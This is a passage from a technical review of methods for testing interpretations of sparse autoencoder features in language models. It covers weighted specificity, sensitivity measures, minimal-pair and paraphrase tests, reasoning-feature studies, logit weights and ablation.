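The share of Arabic tokens falls from 98% at the top of the range to 25% at the bottom, so a single figure for specificity depends heavily on how much the weak activations count. One answer is to weight each activation by its size. A reply to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the formula for the Golden Gate Bridge feature:

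weighted specificity = (sum of activations on text about the bridge) / (sum of all activations)

In the previous section's invented landmark example, weighting raises the specificity from 10% to 57%. Bricken and colleagues drew a weighted histogram for the Arabic feature and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic script.

The reply defends the weighting with Bricken and colleagues' argument that stronger activations have larger effects. It still counts weak activations that don't fit the hypothesis as a fault, because researchers also use features to explain other features. If a later feature takes its input from the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and that feature is usually active for some other reason, then an explanation of the later feature that mentions only the bridge will usually be wrong. A case study should give both weighted and unweighted figures, because weighted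 figures emphasize strong activations and unweighted figures count all activations equally.

Neither figure shows why a feature fires weakly on text that doesn't fit. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons, which an investigator can partly tell apart. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present. If so, the feature should fire weakly on a vague mention of a bridge in California and more strongly once the text names the bridge. Or the feature might fire most on central examples and less on related ones, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature seems to do with other San Francisco landmarks. In that case, adding detail about another landmark, such as Alcatraz, should not raise the activation to the level for the bridge.

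Weak activations may also result from flaws in the autoencoder or interference within the model. The autoencoder may have failed to separate two features cleanly, or a feature's direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one. The model's own directions may also interfere with one another. In all these cases, weak activations should appear on text whose features have directions close to the tested one, even if a person would see no connection in meaning.

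The last possibility is that the interpretation is slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for transit infrastructure that fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. It also fires on wormholes and, weakly, on mechanical instructions about which through-hole to use for a part. These could be loose associations, or the feature might represent a different concept, such as ways of getting through or across something. An investigator could test this with sentences about needles, pipes and mountain passes, and with sentences about bus timetables that mention no route.

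Some weak activations may not matter. The team observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without adding much to the reconstruction error. JumpReLU autoencoders have such a threshold built in, so their features may have fewer weak activations to explain.

### Concepts that a program cannot recognise

Nobody can write a short program that recognises neuroscience or tourist attractions. For features like these, Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, read about 1,000 activating passages per feature and rate how well the description fitted each one:

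| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The team rated how well the text that activated each of four features matched the feature's description, and plotted the ratings against activation strength. The features were for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. All the strong activations matched the descriptions well, and the match got worse as the activations weakened. The team checked some of the ratings by hand. They also rated random features and random neurons from the previous layer, and found that the features were significantly more specific than the neurons.

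The rubric replaces the proxy's yes or no with a judgement of relevance, which makes the results harder to interpret. A score of 1 requires only a vague connection somewhere in the passage, and a broad description will also score well on a lot of text unrelated to the feature. For the Arabic feature, 81% is impressive because the base rate is only 0.13%. Rating random passages with the same rubric would provide a base rate for the rubric scores.

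The rubric covers only passages on which the feature fired, so it can't measure sensitivity. That would require a fair sample of text, which the team could not gather at scale. In one basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in six languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language. This is good evidence that the feature is not tied to English words, but these sentences are very clear examples of the concept, so the check doesn't show whether the feature also fires on less obvious references.

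Two months later, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson described a harder test in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results. They searched existing text for each of the same four concepts instead of producing text about them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for relevance to each concept, on a scale from 0 to 10. For snippets rated 9 or 10, the researchers used a generous criterion, counting a feature as having detected the concept if it fired on even one token. Too few snippets mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge to give a result, but the other three features did not fire at all on most of the snippets about their concepts.

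For example, the brain sciences feature did not fire on a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from regrowing through scar tissue, even though the passage was rated 10 for relevance to brain sciences. The tourist attractions feature did not fire on a passage about Angkor Wat, and the transit feature did not fire on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines.

The problem may lie as much in the descriptions as in the features. The strongest examples of the brain sciences feature are people recommending books on neuroscience or asking whether to study it. The description "Discussions of neuroscience and related academic research on brains or minds" fits these examples, but it also fits laboratory reports on proteins, which are a different kind of text. If the feature responds to people talking about the field, we shouldn't expect it to activate on the nerve-fibre passage.

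Choosing a more sensitive feature did not solve the problem. The three features were already among the most responsive 0.1 to 10% in the autoencoder. The feature that responded to the most brain sciences snippets seemed to fire on descriptions of experiments with human subjects, which need not be about the brain. For tourist attractions, a feature for the history of such places fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 but missed some with lower ratings. Other features covered part of what the original ones missed. For example, one fired close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature did not. But the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept this way, so they could not rule out that the autoencoder had failed to capture some of the model's knowledge.

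### Testing sensitivity with generated text

The 2024 test depended on a written description, so a failure could come from the feature or from the description. Tian, Tian and Hu removed the description in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). For each feature, they collected 15 activating examples: the ten strongest, and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. Each example was the active token with ten tokens on either side. They gave these examples to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of new texts on which it fires. In early trials, they also gave the model an automatically generated label for the feature, but the new texts then activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

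They tested an autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of their examples after the examples were cut to 21 tokens. Most of these features scored well. But of the 1,347 whose automatic labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. These shares are a little smaller than the paper's phrase "many interpretable features" suggests, but large enough that an investigator can't assume a well-labelled feature is sensitive. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

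A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples. To check this, annotators compared new texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they judged 79% indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. They judged 83% of 24 real activating texts indistinguishable, and rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as unrelated or weakly related. The samples are small, and one annotator was also one of the researchers, but bad generation doesn't explain most of the failures. Copying doesn't explain the successes either, since the generated texts shared runs of five or more tokens with the examples slightly less often than the examples did with one another.

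The human check does not rule out that a feature responds to a detail that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the annotators noticed, such as a grammatical construction that all 15 examples happen to share. The feature would then look insensitive to the topic even though it was perfectly sensitive to the construction. The score is therefore more accurately described as sensitivity to whatever a careful reader thinks the examples have in common. Tian and colleagues describe it as the sensitivity one would measure with a perfect explanation. Sensitivity to the concept a reader sees in the examples is still the right thing to measure for someone who wants to use the feature to detect that concept.

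Ten texts per feature are enough to estimate average sensitivity over thousands of features, but not the sensitivity of a single feature. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 has about a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer of the ten texts. With 100 texts, the standard error would be about 0.05. The investigator can also compare the texts on which the feature fails to fire with those on which it fires, and look for the detail that makes the difference.

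Because the new texts imitate the examples, they can't reveal failures on unfamiliar kinds of text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested one such case with Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one into the other, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in their letters. When the same content appeared in different languages, scripts and wordings, the sets of features that fired had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for a random baseline, so many features do respond to meaning across languages. But features whose labels described a meaning missed it up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. The gap was larger in deeper layers, and nothing in the labels indicated it. An investigator who has tested a feature only on English should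 therefore limit the claim to English, or test the same sentences in other languages, as Templeton and colleagues did for the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Sensitivity in larger autoencoders

Sensitivity also depends on the autoencoder. Tian and colleagues applied their method to 29 JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google's collection for its Gemma 2 models. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Average sensitivity also fell with size in seven other sets of autoencoders, each with a different design, including the Matryoshka design, which was meant to avoid the problems of scale. At a given size, autoencoders with more active features per token had higher average sensitivity.

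The filters removed 51% of the features in the smaller Gemma Scope autoencoders and 79% in the largest, which makes the comparison between sizes a little uncertain. The remaining features were common ones that need little context, and nobody knows whether the decline differs among the removed features.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found almost the opposite for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* largest activations. They measured sensitivity as how often a feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase, and varied the autoencoder's size and *k* separately in GPT-2. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while raising the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 barely changed sensitivity.

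The two studies differ in too many ways to say which is right in general. The GPT-2 autoencoders are much smaller than Gemma Scope's. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over all the tokens of a text before applying the autoencoder, so their results describe whole texts, not single tokens. They defined "rare" features as those active on 0.5% to 5% of samples and left out anything rarer, which would include most features in a large autoencoder. Their own test on Gemma 2 9B fits the earlier finding better than it fits their conclusion. With *k* fixed at 64, increasing the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536 lowered sensitivity from 0.672 to 0.647.

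Their account of the cause is more convincing. Other features easily overtake one that is close to the TopK cutoff, even if the evidence for its concept is as strong as before. In one case with *k* = 128, a feature ranked 128th on the original text, 0.022 above the cutoff. A paraphrase moved it down to 155th, so its activation became zero. Paraphrasing eliminated 94.1% of the activations closest to the cutoff, but only 0.6% of those furthest above it.

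The team then tried to fix this by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty applies when a feature that is active on a text does not stay clearly above its nearest competitors on the paraphrase. In GPT-2, on texts not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Sensitivity rose much less in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.929 to 0.946, and fell slightly in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.647 to 0.639. So far, then, the penalty has been shown to work well only in one small model. It also requires training a new autoencoder, whose features may not include the one under study.

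The distance from the cutoff is useful without any retraining. When a TopK feature is inactive on text that contains its concept, an investigator can check its encoder score from before the selection. If the score is positive and just below the cutoff, the feature responded to the text, but enough other features scored higher to exclude it. If the score is zero or negative, the encoder did not detect the concept, and the hypothesis or the feature needs to be re-examined.

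## Testing the interpretation with constructed inputs

Existing text cannot separate two concepts that almost always occur together. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 passages in which someone works through a problem, and 9,800 of them contain the phrase "let me think". The phrase also occurs in 200 other passages. A feature that detects only the phrase would fire on the 9,800 passages and the 200 others. The interpretation "working through a problem" would be wrong, but it would have a specificity and a sensitivity of 98%. Someone who read 50 random activating passages would find one exception on average, and could easily dismiss it as noise.

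Exceptions would be just as rare in a larger corpus, so it is easier to write the missing cases than to search for them: worked problems without the phrase, and passages that contain the phrase but no worked problem.

### Minimal pairs, near misses and paraphrases

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in a single property. If the feature fires on only one of them, that property made the difference, at least in that context. A near miss leaves out the concept but keeps what usually appears with it, which tests whether that is enough to activate the feature. A paraphrase expresses the concept in different words, which tests whether the feature depends on the original wording.

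Suppose a feature has the automatic label "apologies". It might respond to the word "sorry", to any expression of regret or sympathy, or to someone accepting blame.

| Sentence | If it detects "sorry" | If it detects regret or sympathy | If it detects accepting blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry I broke your cup | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| I'm sorry your cup broke | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| Your cup is in a sorry state | Fires | Silent | Silent |
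| I'm the one who broke your cup | Silent | Silent | Fires |

Most of the feature's top examples will resemble the first sentence, which fits all three hypotheses. Each of the other sentences counts against at least one hypothesis, whatever the result. Writing down the predictions before running the model makes it harder to adjust the hypothesis afterwards.

The result from one pair may depend on incidental properties of its sentences, such as their length, so the investigator should repeat the contrast in several contexts. In a model that processes text from left to right, changing a word can affect activations only on that word and later ones, so the change has to come at or before the token where the investigator measures the feature.

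Paraphrases are hard to write because a small change in wording often changes the meaning. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Sripad Karne had Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrase 300 English sentences. The instructions were to keep names, numbers and technical terms, stay within 30% of the original length, and preserve the strength of each claim, so that "sometimes" did not become "often". Claude then translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers checked for flipped negations, changed tenses, reversed comparisons, swapped subjects and objects, and unnatural phrasing. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest. If a feature fails to fire on an unchecked paraphrase, that is therefore only weak evidence against the interpretation.

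### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues used constructed inputs to find out what the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to. They started with a short Python function for adding two numbers, with one variable misspelt as "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously once the misspelling appeared. Several explanations fitted this result, and the team eliminated them one at a time.

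| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It detects something specific to Python | Similar bugs in the languages C and Scheme | Fires, so not specific to Python |
| It detects typos of any kind | Typos in English prose | Silent, so not a general typo detector |
| It detects typos in code | Division by zero, and invalid input to a function | Fires, so not limited to typos |

The second test is a near miss that keeps the misspelling but removes the code, and the third does the reverse. Neither would have been easy to find among the feature's strongest natural examples, two of which contain functions named "thisFunctionCrashes" and "hahahaICrash". Someone who read only those might have concluded that the feature responds to names that mention crashing, but it also responds to "rihgt", which doesn't mention crashing.

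The team concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of code errors, but did not claim it covers all of them. They suspected that many features represent different kinds of error. Another pair of inputs would help show whether the feature responds to code that fails or to code that merely looks wrong. One program would misspell "right" as "rihgt" everywhere and run normally, while the other would misspell it only once and fail.

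The clamping tests suggest that the feature represents code that fails. When the team fixed the feature at a high value, Claude produced an error message for correct code. With the feature fixed at a large negative value, Claude ignored a real bug and predicted the output that the program would have given without it. When the team also added ">>>", the Python prompt for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the code correctly. A feature that only marked odd spelling would be unlikely to have these effects. However, the rewriting depended on the details of the prompt, and a feature's activation is never negative in normal operation, so these tests show what the direction can do under unusual conditions.

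### A feature for functions that add

The same team studied a feature that fires on the names of functions that perform addition. Their minimal pair used a function with the uninformative name "bar". The feature fired on "bar" when the program defined it to add but not when the program defined it to multiply, so the feature could not have been responding to the name alone.

The feature might still have been responding to a plus sign in the function's own definition. To test this, the team redefined "bar" so that it only called another function, "foo", which did the adding. The feature fired on "bar" again, but not when "bar" instead called "goo", which multiplied. The feature therefore tracks what a function does through at least one intermediate call, which is hard to explain by any word or symbol next to the name.

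Two further results suggest that the model uses the feature. When Claude had to run code containing an addition function, the feature was among the ten with the strongest estimated influence on the output. When the team clamped the feature on in code that did not add, Claude behaved as if the code included an addition. It is still unclear whether the feature responds to addition itself or to the plus sign. In Python, a plus sign also joins two pieces of text, and the function "sum" adds numbers without a plus sign, so testing both cases would answer the question.

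### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

Judging whether a passage contains reasoning is much harder than checking whether a function adds. Researchers disagree about whether single features represent reasoning in models that write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (March 2025), Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues observed that reasoning models consistently use the vocabulary of human reasoning, such as "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however". They looked for features that fire selectively on these words in an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Because the words signal uncertainty and self-reflection, features active on them may take part in the reflection, but a feature that detected only the words would pass the same selection.

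In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested the causal effect of features in small Pythia models given mathematical word problems. They copied a few features from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one, which raised the model's score for the answer. The copied features therefore carried useful information, but they did not necessarily represent reasoning.

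In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test candidate reasoning features with a series of constructed inputs. They require a genuine reasoning feature to fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, to stay inactive on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and to keep firing when a paraphrase preserves the reasoning.

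They chose candidates by the contrastive method common in this field. For each feature, they took its highest activation in each of 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general text, all 64 tokens long, and computed Cohen's *d*:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A *d* of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The 100 features with the highest *d* became the candidates. The team made this selection in 22 configurations, which varied the model, the layer, the reasoning dataset and the method of ranking features. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average *d* was between 0.68 and 1.04, a medium to large difference by the usual conventions, though the groups still overlap a lot. In one configuration where the team ranked features by how well they separated the two kinds of text, the top candidates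 activated more strongly on a reasoning passage than on a general one only 67% of the time.

**Inserting words.** The first test was whether a few words could activate a candidate outside reasoning. For each feature, the team found the words and short phrases with the highest average activation. They inserted three words, two two-word phrases or one three-word phrase into passages of general text and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of inserting the material and kept the one with the largest effect, again measured by Cohen's *d*. Averaging their results over the 14 main configurations gives this picture:

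| Effect of the inserted words | Average share of candidates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Large (*d* of at least 0.8) | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

The paper's headline figure, that 45 to 90% of candidates respond to inserted words, combines the first three rows, which cover very different effect sizes. If activations followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that an altered passage produced a higher activation than an unaltered one 56% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. At a *d* of 0.8, the figure would be 71%. Only the large effects seriously threaten the interpretation, and somewhat under half of the candidates show them.

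The range also leaves out eight configurations, and including them widens it to between 43 and 96%. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8% of candidates showed a large effect, so strong dependence on single words does not occur in every model. Even in Gemma 3, the inserted words did not fully reproduce the effect of reasoning text. In one configuration for the 12-billion-parameter model, they raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text.

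The team ran a second test on up to 20 features from each configuration, chosen from those on which inserted words had a negligible effect. Gemini 3 Pro read each feature's most activating words and passages, proposed what the feature detected, and tried to write two kinds of counterexample. A false positive was a passage without reasoning that raised the activation above half the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A false negative was a paraphrase of a strongly activating reasoning passage on which the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini wrote five of each kind per round for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it had three successes of each kind, and then classified the feature.

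None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature fired equally strongly on text about planning how to solve a problem and text about wiping a table, as long as the text contained "First, I need to", but it did not fire on a paraphrase about dividing nine cookies among three friends that left out the phrase. "Reasoning" is clearly the wrong interpretation of this feature.

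### How much the negative result shows

Other counterexamples are weaker. One supposedly non-reasoning passage begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated". Its narrator then looks up the recommended pressure and works out which tyre is low. This is ordinary practical reasoning, so a feature for planning should fire on it. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. One original passage contained a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI, but its paraphrase only stated where the risks are greatest, so a feature that responds to deliberation should not fire on it.

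Gemini wrote the hypotheses and counterexamples and also gave the verdicts, with no human check like the one in Karne's study. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a study of autoencoders that represent whole passages, one DeepSeek model wrote the reasoning passages and their paired controls, and another did the judging. The judge was not told which autoencoder it was scoring, and each feature's description was final before scoring began. The two models could still make the same mistakes.

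A more serious gap is that Ma and colleagues did not include a positive control, a feature with a well-supported interpretation, so nobody knows how many such features would pass the procedure. Some might fail, because Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. The paraphrase test also essentially measures sensitivity, and as the previous section described, even features with good labels sometimes fail to fire on new texts that closely resemble their examples. Running a few features like the code-error feature through the same steps would show how much of the zero-out-of-248 result is specific to reasoning.

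The second condition is also strict. Words such as "wait, let me reconsider" are evidence of reasoning, so a feature that tracked how likely a passage was to contain reasoning should respond to them somewhat, and it would fail the condition for doing so. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that cues and reasoning are intertwined, and that their results do not exclude features that respond to both. The results also do not exclude reasoning that is spread over many features. But they do show that a difference in activation between reasoning and other text is poor evidence for a reasoning feature, because features that respond to a stock phrase easily pass that test.

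The team also steered the model with its top three candidate features at one layer, adding each at twice its maximum activation, and reported minimal changes or lower accuracy. The changes were minimal for only one of the three. Another feature lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. The third lowered it to 20.2%, and also lowered accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from 26.7% to 10.0%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a score of 13.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. These drops cannot show whether the features take part in reasoning without a comparison to an equally strong push in an unrelated direction.

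### Why sparsity might favour a cue word

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They model the activation vector on a reasoning passage as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here *v₁* is the direction of a cue that appears in all reasoning, such as "wait", and *a* is its strength. The vector *g* stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random, spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. All the directions are at right angles to each other, and the autoencoder already has a feature for each.

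The autoencoder then minimises the squared error plus λ times the total size of the activations. Because the directions are at right angles, it can treat each one separately. The best solution shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. The cue is one large component, so it loses little. The varying part has a fixed total size, so the more directions it spreads over, the smaller each component becomes, until almost all of them fall below λ/2 and are set to zero.

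Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and λ is 0.2. The cue's component shrinks from 1 to 0.9, which keeps 81% of its squared length however many other directions there are. The varying part keeps 72% of its squared length on average if it spreads over 4 directions, 15% if it spreads over 100, and 0.04% if it spreads over 900. The theorem gives a general upper limit on what survives:

expected squared length kept ≤ b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

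The function φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, so the limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. Similarly, if a TopK autoencoder allows *K* active features, they capture at most on the order of *K* log *k* / *k* of the varying part.

The calculation explains why an autoencoder would keep a stable direction and lose diffuse variation. It does not show that the stable direction in reasoning text is a word. The model assumes this, and also assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If all reasoning shared a second direction, for example one that marked a claim as still under test, the same formula would preserve it. The team fairly presents the theorem as motivation for the experiments. Experiments would have to determine whether reasoning is as diffuse as the model assumes.

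The cue can also be a text's length or formatting. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 problem attempts that had earned a high reward in training with 1,000 that had earned a low one. They trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts, and a selected subset of its features separated the two groups cleanly. But the high-reward attempts were also much longer, and 99% of them had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward attempts. A simple classifier using only the words scored a random high-reward attempt above a random low-reward one 75% of the time on new texts. Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section were enough to reach 70%, although that figure varied a lot between test runs.

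The features may therefore track whether a solution is finished more than whether it is good. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions of the same length and completeness would distinguish these possibilities. When features are chosen by contrasting two groups of texts, training a text classifier first is also an easy precaution, since it shows which superficial differences the features could be responding to.

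### The same meaning in another script

Changing the script of a sentence, as in Karne's Serbian test from the previous section, gives a nearly perfect minimal pair. Karne searched 300 professionally translated sentences for features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. The two differ in language, script and wording, so a feature that fires on both probably responds to something in the meaning. Karne kept the features whose labels on Neuronpedia described a meaning and counted how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

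| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

On unrelated sentences, the features failed to fire 77 to 96% of the time, so most of them were not active everywhere. The gap between the two Serbian columns is the easiest to interpret, because a difference in meaning cannot explain it. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model saw most often in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web. The gap between English and Serbian is harder to interpret, because the reworded English sentences are variants of the ones used to choose the features, which makes failures in English less likely.

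Two problems limit what these failures show about a single feature. Karne recorded activations only on the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fired on the relevant word but was inactive by the end would count as a failure. Karne also checked 60 failures by hand. In 92% of them, the label described the feature's top examples at least partly, but the labelled concept was present in the sentence, even partly, in only 58%. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on English and Russian sentences without the labelled concept. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness", for example, fired on a sentence about negotiations over prisoners' demands. Many of the failures therefore show that the label was wrong, and are little evidence of whether the feature responds to its true concept in Serbian. It makes sense to correct the label using English text before testing it in other languages.

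### Matching the size of the edit

Removing a concept from a text also changes the text in other ways, and a large edit may alter many features regardless of what it removes. This effect is difficult to measure in language but easy to measure in recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) used EEG to measure how much the size of an edit matters.

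They ran the recordings through two models built for EEG and one built for images, and trained autoencoders on the models' activations. They then removed the alpha band (8 to 12 cycles per second) from the signal. As a control, or "sham", they removed an equally wide band between 30 and 34 cycles per second. For each edit, they measured the change in how often each feature fired, averaged over all features. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing alpha had on average 7.33 times the effect of the sham. That looks like strong evidence that the features are sensitive to alpha.

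But EEG signals are stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha also distorted the recordings 3 to 8 times as much as the sham edit did. The team therefore mixed the more distorted version of each recording with the original until both edits had changed it by the same amount. Most of the apparent preference for alpha turned out to come from the size of the edit. The average ratio fell to 1.42, and in 8 of the 27 combinations removing alpha had no more effect than the sham.

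The remaining difference does not show that the features are specific to alpha, because the team compared alpha with only one other band. If removing the band between 4 and 8 cycles, at the same level of distortion, had 1.6 times the effect of the sham, the features would be more sensitive to that band than to alpha, and "alpha feature" would be a poor name for any of them. The measurement is also an average over the whole autoencoder. In a TopK autoencoder, an edit can make features swap places among the *k* largest without any of them representing what the edit removed.

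Cao and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how large this problem is for language models. An investigator can still guard against it by matching edits on the number of tokens they change and on how far they move the model's activation vector at the layer under study. The second kind of matching can hide part of a real effect, because a concept that is important to the model's computation may move the vector further for that reason. Results are therefore worth reporting both with and without this matching.

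Using many control edits is just as important. For the code-error feature, the target edit might correct a bug, while the controls rename a variable that works, change a comment or swap two independent lines. If the feature responds more to the correction than to any of 19 matched controls, the probability of this by chance is one in 20, compared with one in two for a single control.

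## Measuring what the feature does to the model's output

Constructed inputs show what makes a feature fire, but not whether the model uses it. Measuring the feature's effect on the model's output tests this directly. It also gives independent evidence for the interpretation, because the autoencoder's training didn't use the model's output.

The investigator may already know which tokens the feature promotes, though, because dashboards list them beside the examples that activate the feature, and some automatic labels draw on both. An effect on those tokens is then less surprising. Templeton and colleagues avoided this problem by interpreting features only from the text that activated them, then steering in contexts where the features were inactive.

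### Logit weights

Logit weights are the quickest estimate of a feature's effect, because the calculation needs only the weights of the model and the autoencoder. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the autoencoder splits up the neurons of the MLP layer, so the calculation follows a feature from those neurons to the output:

logit weights of feature i = dᵢ · W_out · C · S · W_U

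The decoder direction *dᵢ* is the amount the feature adds to each neuron, and W_out maps the neurons' activity into the residual stream. Before unembedding, the model normalises the stream by subtracting the mean of its values and dividing by their spread. C subtracts the mean, and S approximates the division with a fixed factor for each dimension. The unembedding matrix W_U then produces one number for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's number by the feature's activation estimates how much the feature changes that token's logit. For a feature of the residual stream, the calculation leaves out W_out.

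Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so the team shifted each feature's weights to make the median zero. When the feature's activation is 6, a token with a weight of 0.5 gains 3 logits relative to a token with the median weight, which multiplies its odds relative to that token by e³, or about 20.

A histogram of the Arabic feature's logit weights has two peaks. Most of the vocabulary is in a large peak around zero. A much smaller peak lies far to the right and seems to consist of Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them, including the two that most often begin an Arabic letter. The team suspects that the spread around zero is interference, meaning that those weights would ideally be exactly zero but cannot be because the model's features share dimensions. The matching feature in their second model supports this, since Arabic tokens have high weights in both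 models but the weights in the central peak are largely uncorrelated.

A feature can be good even if its weights don't form two clean peaks. The base64 feature's weights change gradually from ordinary tokens to base64 tokens, because many tokens that occur in base64 also occur in other text. For example, "fr" can be part of a base64 string or an abbreviation for French.

Bricken and colleagues list three ways in which logit weights can overstate how much the model uses a feature. The weights may be too small to matter even when multiplied by the feature's activation. The feature may fire only where other features have made the promoted tokens extremely unlikely, so that raising a token by 3 logits still leaves it 12 below the most likely token. Finally, the fixed scaling factors may poorly approximate the real normalisation, which depends on everything else in the residual stream. In deeper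 models, logit weights can also understate a feature's importance, because they leave out any effect that passes through later layers.

### Ablation

Ablation measures the effect on real text. The investigator runs the model up to the layer under study, computes the feature's activation, subtracts the feature's contribution and runs the remaining layers:

x′ = x − f(x)d

Because the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, comparing the untouched model's output with the output after replacing *x* with the reconstruction minus the feature measures the effect of the reconstruction error as well as the feature. Hoang and colleagues avoid this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without. Subtracting the feature from the original vector, as in the formula, also works because both runs then keep the part of *x* that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

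A common measure is the change in loss on each token. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If ablation lowers *p* from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss rises by ln 2, about 0.69, so the feature was helping the prediction. If the loss falls, the feature was making the prediction worse. These effects are hard to see in an average over all text. If a feature fires on one token in 1,000 and ablating it raises the loss by 0.5 on each of those tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.0005.

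Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature throughout a short passage in which it fired on every token. The model became worse at predicting all the Arabic tokens and better at predicting the full stop. In the other passages they show, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. The effects were larger where the feature was more active. These results confirm the estimate from the logit weights, and a feature for Arabic script could be expected to cause this error on punctuation.

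Ablating every feature active on a prompt takes one run of the model per feature and token. Templeton and colleagues therefore also used a faster linear estimate, called attribution:

attribution = f(x) × (d · g)

Here *g* is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which describes how that difference responds to small changes in the activation vector. In the case studies, attribution and ablation had a correlation of 0.8.

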